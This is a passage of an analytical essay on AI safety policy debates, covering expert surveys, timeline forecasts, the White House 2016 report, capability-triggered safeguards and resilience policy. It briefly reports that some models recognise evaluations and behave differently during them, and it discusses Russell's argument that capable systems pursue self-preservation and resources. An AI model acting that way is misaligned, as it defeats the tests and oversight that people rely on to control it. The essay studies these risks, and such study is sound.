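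Etzioni published the result that September in MIT Technology Review as evidence that few experts believe AI is a threat to humanity. He drew this conclusion from the answers by treating anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. They mainly argued that a risk doesn't have to be imminent to warrant concern. Bostrom had written in his book that no part of his argument depended on a breakthrough being close. Russell had answered Etzioni's question with "more than 25 years", and was surprised to see his answer used as evidence that he wasn't worried. They said the same reasoning would imply that people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change and scold anyone who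 mentions them.

Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom did ask, in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could just as easily have reported that 75% of experts consider superintelligence inevitable.

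Dafoe and Russell made the stronger case, though Bostrom's survey was weaker than they made it sound, because only 29 of the 100 researchers replied. Etzioni's own figures do little to support his case. Six of his 80 respondents expected superintelligence within 25 years, and 20 ruled it out. A share of respondents isn't a probability, but these answers make it hard to call the chance of superintelligence negligible.

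The exchange exposes a weakness in the 2015 paper, which tied its long-term research to the chance that AI succeeds "in the foreseeable future". If Etzioni is right that people can't foresee anything beyond 25 years, then by Russell's own estimate AI would probably succeed too late to meet that condition. In his 2016 reply, Russell dropped the condition and defended concern about a risk however far off, which is a broader claim and probably closer to what he believed all along.

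Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said the White House's report had eased some of his worry about this misrepresentation. He said only that time would tell on the remaining disagreements.

### Why the date still matters for starting now

The usual reason for starting work early on a risk that isn't imminent is that the work takes a long time. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of safety research said that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists generally did. They wanted to start anyway because they thought a good outcome would require several decades of research and coordination, as with climate change.

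This is a good argument, but it relies on an assumption about timelines, because several decades of work are urgent only if superintelligence might be several decades away. Suppose a research programme takes 20 years and helps only if researchers finish it before superintelligence arrives. Funding it now rather than in ten years makes a difference only if superintelligence arrives between 20 and 30 years from now.

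| Superintelligence arrives in | Start now | Start in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | Too late | Too late |
| 25 years | Finished in time | Too late |
| 60 years | Finished in time | Finished in time |

Starting now makes a difference only if superintelligence arrives between 20 and 30 years from now. The earlier example assumed a 1% chance of a $100 trillion disaster and research that removes a tenth of the risk. If a tenth of that 1% falls in the ten-year window, starting now is worth 0.1% × 10% × $100 trillion, or $10 billion, more than waiting. If none of it does, the funder would do better to wait for better tools and let the money earn interest. Two people who agree on every number in the insurance argument can therefore disagree about whether to start now, because they can disagree about how much of the risk falls in that window.

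In practice, half a research programme is usually better than none, so the date matters less than it would if research were all-or-nothing, though it still matters.

The size of the risk can also depend on when superintelligence arrives. In Kaufman's *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, Amodei divided intelligence into making predictions, acting on them, and having complex goals. Researchers had put most of their effort into prediction and action, because tasks like winning at Go have goals that are easy to specify. He feared that people would reach AGI with little practice at specifying harder goals. His group was working on this problem by asking people to compare pairs of short video clips and training a model to predict which they would prefer.

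He thought that researchers would probably have time to catch up on goals if AGI arrived late, but might not if it arrived early. In the formula, an early arrival raises *p* and probably lowers *r* for any project that needs many years. Short timelines therefore make safety research more important as a whole but make some kinds of it pointless. A funder who refuses to think about dates can't account for either effect.

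### The White House's same-policy argument

The White House report that had reassured Etzioni was *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy. It argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near-to-medium term whether or not the fears are justified.

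If this is true, it is a better argument than insurance because it doesn't require a probability. Someone whose umbrella keeps off both rain and sun can take it without checking the forecast. But the argument works only for policies that are useful in either case, and the Council didn't examine each possible policy to show that they all are.

The table uses made-up numbers to test it on two measures. One is a testing programme that costs $1 billion and prevents $5 billion in damage from ordinary accidents. The other is a ten-year halt to developing more advanced AI, which costs $2 trillion in lost benefits. If the fears are justified, a $100 trillion catastrophe will happen unless something prevents it. The testing programme removes 0.1% of that risk, and the halt removes 10%. The table's figures are benefits minus costs.

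| Measure | Fears unjustified | Fears justified |
|---|---|---|
| Testing programme | +$4 billion | +$104 billion |
| Ten-year halt | −$2 trillion | +$8 trillion |

The government should pay for the testing programme in either case, as the Council said. Whether the halt is a terrible idea or an excellent one depends on whether the fears are justified, so the government has to estimate how likely that is. With these numbers, the halt is worthwhile only if the probability is above 20%. The same would be true, with different figures, of compulsory licences for powerful models, or of the prohibition on superintelligence that campaigners later called for. For all expensive measures, the same-policy argument reduces to the insurance argument, which requires estimates of *p* and *L*.

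Even for the testing programme, the right amount to spend depends on whether the fears are justified. If they are unjustified, the government shouldn't spend more than $5 billion, since that is all the programme can save, but if they are justified, even $50 billion would be well worth spending for the same result. So a government can use the argument to decide which cheap things to do, but not how much of each to do.

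The Council limited its claim to the near-to-medium term, and this limit depends on a forecast. Of the period's documents that played down superintelligence, the Council's is the least neutral about timelines. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In the cover letter, the president's science adviser John Holdren and chief technology officer Megan Smith called it very unlikely that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years. If that is right, nobody needs to consider a halt in the near term, and the lower row of the table can be ignored. If general AI were five years away, the lower row would be the government's most urgent concern.

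In support of its forecast, the Council said that decades of attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow programs, such as those for translation or strategic games, had made little progress. It recalled in a footnote that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, and that this took 40 years. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had used Rutherford to warn against confident pessimism about a technology, and the Council used Simon to warn against optimism. Both anecdotes are accurate. Together they show that experts forecast badly, which is a reason to take a wide range of dates seriously but not to prefer the late ones.

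Bill Hibbard, who had written a book about superintelligent machines in 2002, thought the forecast had already weakened the policy. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he objected that the government had repeated a comparison of AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought AI should instead be compared to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. The White House report recommended transparency for AI systems that state and local governments run with federal money. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of *all* advanced AI systems, and he blamed the report's narrower recommendation on its underestimate of AI's impact.

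Hibbard's example partly undermines his claim that the forecast matters. He cited Volkswagen, which hid its emissions-test cheating in its cars' code, to show why companies shouldn't be able to keep such software secret. That scandal involved ordinary software, so it supports broad transparency even if superintelligence never arrives. But Hibbard also admitted that disclosure could help people build dangerous systems and that companies and armies would complain of losing their advantage. He wanted governments to watch for powerful AI systems as they watch for nuclear weapons. A government that compares AI to the smartphone is unlikely to accept those risks and burdens, so he was right that the forecast matters here.

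In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) assumed that superintelligence might arrive this century, without trying to show that it was likely, and asked how a government's priorities should shift. They used *X* for the emphasis someone thinks a goal such as economic equality deserves in normal circumstances, and *f*(*X*) for the emphasis it deserves on the way to superintelligence. The function *f* is useful because people with quite different politics, and so different values of *X*, might agree on whether the emphasis should rise or fall.

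In this notation, the Council claims that *f*(*X*) is almost exactly *X* for every near-term policy. Bostrom and his co-authors thought that for many goals it would be very different from *X*. In one of their examples, a superintelligence discovers a cheap and easy way to destroy humanity, perhaps through biotechnology. Preventing anyone from using it could require extreme global surveillance and restraint that almost nobody would otherwise accept. They also worried that developers would race each other and cut back on safety work. The Council could reply that these problems arise during the transition and so don't belong to near-term policy, but that reply depends on the forecast of when the transition will happen.

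### What happened to the forecasts

The forecasts of 2016 haven't strictly failed. Holdren and Smith's 20 years end in October 2036, and the 25 years in Etzioni's question end in March 2041. People have made many shorter-term forecasts since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a number of them with what happened and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred.

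| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI can do with 80% reliability, as measured by the evaluation group METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
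| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, awaiting formal validation |

Superforecasters and the general public did worst, even though superforecasters have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but still underestimated it. He blames this partly on forecasting a rate between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024.

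The last line is the most informative because everyone who answered in December 2024 had published at leading AI conferences. If the September result holds up, what they were asked to predict happened within two years, and their median forecast was about 28 years too late. A 2016 survey of AAAI fellows deserves no more trust than their forecast.

Not everyone underestimated AI, and those who did had not underestimated it in every area. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace it described. They revised that estimate to about 75% in July. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect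 on economic growth or employment by now.

This record strengthens the insurance argument, which only required showing that nobody could confidently call the probability negligible. The experts' errors since then have made such confidence harder to defend. The record weakens the same-policy argument, which depended on general AI being far away. The Council's forecast might still come true, but one of the main reasons for it no longer holds. The Council wrote in a footnote that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, which made it infeasible to generalise from any of them. Ten years later, a single language model can translate, write programs and prove theorems.

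### Commitments triggered by capability

A government or company can promise to act once AI reaches a measured level of ability, without predicting when that will happen. Barack Obama suggested something close to this in a 2016 interview with Wired, which MIRI quoted. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, their children or grandchildren could figure it out.

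The Council had asked researchers what such benchmarks might be, and MIRI reprinted their answers:

- a single system does broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does;
- one method replaces several that used to be separate;
- researchers solve a specific hard problem, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another.

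These signs don't have to appear together. One kind of neural network now handles text, images and code, which once needed different methods, while robots that can clean a house have been much slower to arrive. People who had promised to act on different signs would therefore have acted at very different times.

In a 2020 article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”* reprints with objections, Etzioni proposed watching for warning signs, which he compared to miners' canaries. He thought that when a warning sign appeared, there would still be ample time to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

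AI companies have since made promises of this type. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied stronger safeguards to defined levels of dangerous ability, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework. Such promises are attractive because people with opposite timelines can agree to them without persuading each other. A researcher who thinks an AI will never be able to design a pathogen expects the safeguards never to be required, while one who thinks it will happen next year expects them then. The same-policy argument could not produce such agreement on expensive measures.

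But Etzioni's "ample time" is also a forecast. If safeguards take three years to build and AI needs only one year to get from the warning sign to the dangerous level, the safeguards will come too late even if everyone keeps the promise. So these commitments don't require a forecast of when AI will reach a certain level, but they do assume that its progress won't be too fast or discontinuous once it is near.

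Obama was thinking of decades between the warning and the event. By Todd's figures, the best score on FrontierMath went from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. A company that had chosen 50% as its warning sign would have had less than nine months before the test was nearly useless. FrontierMath doesn't test dangerous abilities, and progress on it may be unusually fast, but that progress is a reason not to count on having years between a warning and the event.

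Todd says he made a related mistake by not fully appreciating that, on the curve AI scores tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score doubles every four months, so that it rises from 2.5% to 10% in eight months. A company that extends this in a straight line will expect 80% to take another six years, but at the same rate of doubling it will take one. A threshold therefore has to be much lower than seems necessary, at a level where the systems still look harmless and the safeguards look like a waste of money.

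When a promise that depends on AI automating its own development takes effect also depends on the test the company picks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers. When the three had agents try open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The promise might therefore take effect very soon or not for years, depending on the kind of test, and companies have an obvious interest in picking the one that takes longer to pass. The warning could also come late if a model recognises a test and behaves differently during it, as some recent models do.

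### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want society to depend less on anyone's warning. Their position is the closest current one to the same-policy argument, and they explain more clearly where that argument stops working.

Two of them had set out the core of it in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor argued there that AI will transform society as electricity did, over a long period and under human control, and that superintelligence is the wrong way to think about it. They recommended policies that make society more resilient, and sorted them by whether they would also be wise if this view were mistaken. Several groups of policies would be:

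- protecting institutions that any shock might damage, such as a free press;
- building up knowledge and skills, for example by funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government and requiring developers to be transparent;
- direct precautions, such as early warning systems, compulsory reports of accidents and legal protection for whistleblowers.

Narayanan and Kapoor call these "no regret" policies and hope that people with very different beliefs about AI can agree on them. These policies belong in the upper row of the table about the White House, and the Council would have recognised most of them.

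Other policies would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. These include encouraging competition, releasing models that anyone can download, and having many regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously pursue these too, while staying ready to change course.

The same-policy argument fails for open release as well as for restrictions like licensing, where being wrong means losing progress. Open release costs a government almost nothing, but its value still depends on who is right about superintelligence. If AI is a normal technology, downloadable models let hospitals and small companies defend themselves. If it isn't, nobody can take back the models already released, so readiness to change course won't help with them.

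In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against extraordinary interventions. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They think the control of nuclear weapons worked, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent to uranium, and competitors can match the best models within months, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to control what people may publish and tighten those controls each year.

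Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their best example is the internet, which let 15-year-olds take down large online shops. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, and using automatic tools that were far better than any human at finding certain vulnerabilities. Governments didn't restrict computers. Attackers had the same tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also stop a terrorist who never used AI.

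They admit that the change wasn't painless, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. They expect AI to affect the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt it, but they concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation. Resilience against misuse therefore can't rely on slow adoption. A hospital that needs three years to replace its software would be exposed in the meantime, as would a company that needs three years to build safeguards.

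By November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had stated their assumptions about capability more openly than most of the 2015–2017 agendas. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They call AI transformative, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. In their view, many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics tend to ignore this because they believe superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

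Kapoor and Narayanan describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Its funding may no longer be neglected. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for work on "societal resilience", and that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year. But the work still has to be carried out, and a term that becomes fashionable this fast can cover almost anything. Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint was mainly about governments, which had taken almost no concrete action even on measures that both sides supported. If they are right, the same-policy argument has a practical weakness as well as a logical one, because people can agree that a policy is wise in every scenario and still not carry it out. A government that neglects the cheap measures may then resort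 to expensive ones in a crisis.

The deepest objection comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its members say they expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, in a loop that ends with systems so capable that any calculation about what AI can't do becomes irrelevant. They may well be wrong about the date, since AI has so far advanced more slowly than in their scenario. But if they are right, patched hospital systems and screened DNA orders would help but fall far short of what is needed. Someone who gives their view even a 10% chance of being right can support all the no-regret policies, and should think much harder about the open release of the most powerful models.

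## Whether the neutral framing persuaded researchers and critics

The agendas of 2015–2017 relied on researchers being able to support the same safety work even if they disagreed completely about superintelligence. Oren Etzioni is a good example. In the summer of 2016, a news article quoted him on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*: "These are the right people asking the right questions." That September, he published his survey of AAAI fellows as evidence that few experts consider AI a threat to humanity. These positions were consistent, because agreeing with the paper didn't require believing in superintelligence.

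Whether the framing worked depends on whether the goal was for researchers to agree that the problems were worth studying, to believe that AI might cause a catastrophe, or to start doing the research. Etzioni's praise is evidence only of the first, and most of the other evidence is also about opinions.

### First reactions

In the discussion that Conn recorded, Amodei told Baum that the reaction to the paper was more positive than he had expected. He remembered most of the headlines being something like "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns". Coverage of FLI's letter the year before had been much more alarmed. It probably helped that several authors worked at Google, which let journalists write about a company behaving responsibly.

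Amodei said that people who worried about long-term risks also liked the paper, although it dealt with shorter-term problems. Bostrom's recommendations to the White House overlapped with the paper's list, which is consistent with Amodei's account. Amodei thought that much of the earlier doubt among people like Etzioni arose because the subject was vague and they couldn't see how anyone would work on it. The paper gave them problems specific enough for a researcher to write a paper about.

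This is one author's account, given two months after publication. A warm reception also partly reflects how little readers had to accept to agree with the paper. The same is true of the thousands of signatures on the FLI letter.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Better evidence comes from the surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts has run since 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. This first survey closed in June 2016, the month *Concrete Problems* came out, so most respondents had probably not read it. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated nearly all the questions and received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778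 researchers in 2023, 15% of those they contacted. Most questions went to a random subset of the respondents.

The most relevant question presents an argument by Stuart Russell. He says that a system's objective may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. If the objective leaves out something people care about, the system will often push that thing to an extreme. For example, if an AI system runs a dam and its objective is only to generate as much electricity as possible, it may flood the farms downstream or leave them dry, whichever yields slightly more power. Russell compares the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

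He also argues that any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task. So his argument isn't capability-neutral. The respondents were judging a case about highly advanced AI, and Amodei and his co-authors had left out much of that case. The surveys can show whether researchers took such concerns more seriously after 2016, but they don't directly test whether the neutral version was persuasive.

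| Answers from AI researchers | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| It is harder or much harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Society should give AI safety research more or much more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Median probability that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
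| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

"Human-level AI" in the table means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2017 paper words the second-highest answer on importance as "an important problem", without the "very". If respondents really saw that milder wording in 2016, the rise since then is larger than it looks.

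AI Impacts read the 2016 answers as broad support for the arguments about AI safety, and noted that a third of researchers thought Russell's problem at least as valuable to work on as others in the field. But 63% thought it less valuable and only 8% thought it more valuable, though 70% called it at least moderately important. These answers are close to Ng's position that a danger may be real but isn't productive to work on yet, and a list of workable problems was well suited to changing that view. By 2022 the share who thought the work less valuable had fallen to 40%, and the share who thought it more valuable had risen to 27%. In 2023 researchers still didn't generally rate the problem above others.

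Researchers' belief in catastrophe hardly changed. The median estimate stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. In all three surveys, the median researcher gave about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. More researchers now think the problem deserves work, but the typical researcher is no more convinced that it will end in disaster, which is the result a successful neutral argument would produce.

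### Why the surveys can't give the agendas the credit

Other causes could have produced the same pattern. AI changed greatly in these years, and researchers who had seen a language model misbehave had reason to take the problem seriously without reading a paper about a cleaning robot.

The figures don't fit very well with the version of this explanation in which researchers became more concerned because they thought human-level AI was closer. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date moved by only one year, while the share who called Russell's problem very important rose by 19 points. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and the expected date moved 13 years closer in a single year, but concern barely changed.

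Researchers could still have been reacting to what systems already did rather than to when human-level AI would arrive. Many of them were also different people from those surveyed earlier. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so had started around 2018, two years after *Concrete Problems*. Opinion in the field may have changed mainly because new people joined it. Perhaps these newcomers learned about AI safety from the agendas, but the published results don't link respondents' opinions to what they had read.

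Differences between samples can be much larger than these changes over time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports asking an audience at Harvard a slightly altered version of one of the 2023 extinction questions. Even before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The audience had chosen to come, which probably explains much of the gap, but AI had also advanced for more than two years, and nobody can separate the two effects.

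The probabilities are rough in any case. Researchers gave a median of 5% to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, but those who were asked a narrower question, about this happening because people couldn't control AI, gave 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. Repeating a question with the same wording avoids some of this problem, so the trends are more reliable than any single percentage.

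People who fear AI may be more likely to fill in surveys about it, a concern Grace addresses in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. More importantly, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. She ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its results weren't yet available when she wrote the FAQ.

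Many researchers still disliked hype even as concern about AI grew. In 2023, 55% of the researchers asked said that people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

### Which arguments researchers like

*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports a small pilot study that came closer to testing the framing itself. About 28 randomly selected authors from machine learning conferences rated introductory texts and talks on AI safety. They scored each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

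The researchers most liked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman, and then pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. They least liked essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which argue for catastrophic risk at length and are popular with people who already worry about it. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and for more from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and a focus on existential risk.

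This result seems to favor the approach Steinhardt and Schulman took in *Concrete Problems*, but Gates and Burns hadn't asked how much each item changed anyone's mind. Readers of the study quickly raised this problem. Steinhardt's posts are mostly about how AI systems change as they grow, and discuss risk only in part of the last one. One commenter pointed out that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won. Another guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy the posts and go on with their career unaffected.

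The second-place talk also makes the result harder to interpret. Gates spent all of it on alignment and existential risk, and researchers still preferred it to most of the alternatives. It was about a survey of researchers much like the audience, so it could address the objections they actually had. Gates was also running the study and hadn't yet paid the participants, which may have influenced their ratings, though they seemed willing to criticise. Researchers may object less to hearing about catastrophe than to hearing about it from outsiders who argue like philosophers. A commenter suggested testing this by swapping the authors' names. If this explanation is right, the agendas left out more than they needed to.

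Field (2025) reached a different view of what researchers need to hear in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field contacted 1,090 people, and 111 replied, two thirds of them academics. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can always be switched off. The other sees advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

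Of the respondents, 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a person can think public discussion exaggerates the risks and still want engineers to investigate them, much as Etzioni did.

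Field also asked which ideas people knew. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. By that measure, the 2016 vocabulary hadn't spread very far in eight years. But specialist terms rarely spread widely, and 41% knew as little about Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning.

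The least concerned respondents knew the least about safety concepts, and Field concludes that advocates should start by explaining those concepts clearly. The causation could easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about instrumental convergence. In addition, most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship. If Field is right, however, an agenda that doesn't explain why advanced AI might resist control leaves out what would have changed its readers' minds.

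### Hendrycks's plan for recruiting researchers

Dan Hendrycks openly chose the opposite strategy. In 2021 he, Schulman, Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini published "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", a successor to the 2016 paper in style and authorship. Hendrycks explained the strategy in the Alignment Newsletter, most of whose readers already cared about existential risk.

He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety. He thought agendas only about AGI would never attract that many, because most academics would not consider the subject. He planned to win researchers over by offering them interesting problems and trying to make solving them prestigious, rather than with "alignment philosophy arguments". The paper avoids the term "AGI", and it either leaves existential risk implicit or calls it "permanent catastrophe".

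Hendrycks had two main reasons for wanting many more safety researchers. Reliable systems come from many small improvements, and a few dedicated people can't produce enough of them. He also thought that a field that ignores its existing risks would be even harder to interest in unfamiliar ones. He accepted some of the misdirected work that Muehlhauser had worried about in order to gain thousands of researchers.

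He then went through the paper's problems for the newsletter's readers and explained how each relates to existential risk. He considered anomaly detection, for example, indispensable for noticing engineered microbes and deceptive AI systems, though it sounds like a way to catch faulty inputs. He wrote that he would have enjoyed discussing this in the paper.

Giving two audiences different reasons for the same work raises a question of honesty. Commenters on Gates and Burns's study argued about a similar plan, in which researchers would hear uncontroversial arguments first and alarming ones months later. One was frightened by the idea of choosing arguments because they convince people rather than because they are true. The person who had suggested the plan replied that he would never say anything untrue, and that drawing attention to a topic leaves people freer to disagree than pushing a conclusion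 does. Hendrycks has a decent defence against a charge of dishonesty, since he published his reasons where anyone could read them. But a researcher who saw only the paper would not have known all his reasons for thinking the work mattered.

It is much harder to establish how much research any of this produced. In 2016 Amodei said that a number of people who wanted to work on safety had approached him since he joined OpenAI, and that too small a share of researchers had been working on it a year earlier. Baum doubted that agreement would be enough. When he was an engineer and raised the social effects of their research, his colleagues would listen politely and then tell him to get back to work. Amodei had met that attitude too and didn't mind it, as long as enough other people took up the subject.

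In Grace's 2023 survey, 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who work on existential safety. It is far below a third, but Hendrycks would also have counted people who make image classifiers more reliable and never think about smarter-than-human machines. Most of the 70% who wanted society to give safety research more priority presumably did other research themselves.

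### The objection that superintelligence is a distraction

Another group of critics thought AI was already doing serious harm and that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from it. In a 2016 article for The New York Times, Kate Crawford of Microsoft called such talk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2016), who quotes her in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, lists problems critics had in mind, including racial and gender bias, violence by military robots, and injuries from self-driving cars.

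Baum thought people could work on both kinds of danger at once. He recommended that AI researchers care more about social benefit, that governments build expertise, and that more people do technical work on safety. His example of technical work was preventing side effects. A drone that hunts terrorists shouldn't kill civilians, and a superintelligence that trades shares shouldn't physically attack people.

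This is a fair answer to Crawford where the problems are the same. It works less well for bias, and it doesn't fully work for the drone. Someone who objects to military robots may object to the mission as well as the side effects, in which case improving the objective function won't satisfy them.

The distraction objection is also partly about money and influence, according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023). Those who study present harms complained that their opponents were better at recruiting students and placing allies in influential positions, and that companies had fired people for raising concerns about existing systems while investing heavily in alignment. Some of their opponents deny any such imbalance. The article also notes that talk of existential risk can help AI companies by making their products sound powerful and their jobs sound important.

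An agenda that leaves out superintelligence avoids some of this criticism. *Concrete Problems* was unlikely to distract regulators from biased hiring software. FLI's letters suggest that reactions also depend heavily on what a document asks for. Its 2015 letter, which mostly asked for research, attracted sceptics like Etzioni. Its March 2023 letter, which asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months, attracted more than 30,000 signatures and bitter criticism from people who worked on AI policy. But the second letter asked for a much bigger concession, so its tone about the future can't fully explain the criticism.

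The distraction objection holds up poorly as a claim about what AI researchers care about. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern various dangers deserve over the next thirty years. False information deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86% of respondents, and worsening inequality according to 71%. The same survey produced the 5% median for extinction, so the respondents' views on extinction hadn't crowded out more ordinary worries. But the survey can't settle the complaint about resources, because it measured concern rather than funding, and a grant for one project is money that another doesn't get.

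### Raji and Dobbe's test of the concrete problems

Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe objected instead that the concrete problems weren't concrete enough, a criticism that leaving out superintelligence doesn't address. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), they took three problems from what they describe as a commonly cited taxonomy and compared them with things that had gone wrong in practice.

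Their examples for safe exploration are two fatal car crashes. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber on a test drive killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her because she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture" for what seems to be a standard technical failure with no human supervisor to correct it.

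In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot didn't distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time. The NTSB found that he relied too much on Autopilot and didn't understand its limits, and that Tesla's method of keeping drivers attentive was ineffective. In both crashes, the people who should have used the safety feature engineers had built didn't use it.

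For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe chose IBM's Watson, a system meant to recommend cancer treatments. A Texas hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws kept Watson from learning from patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles instead. When a new drug proved highly effective against tumours with a particular mutation, regulators approved it on the evidence of 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The hospital's doctors never trusted Watson enough to use it on real patients. Amodei and his co-authors had described the general problem that checking the true objective takes a lot of time or money, but Raji and Dobbe suggest that machine learning was the wrong tool for this job.

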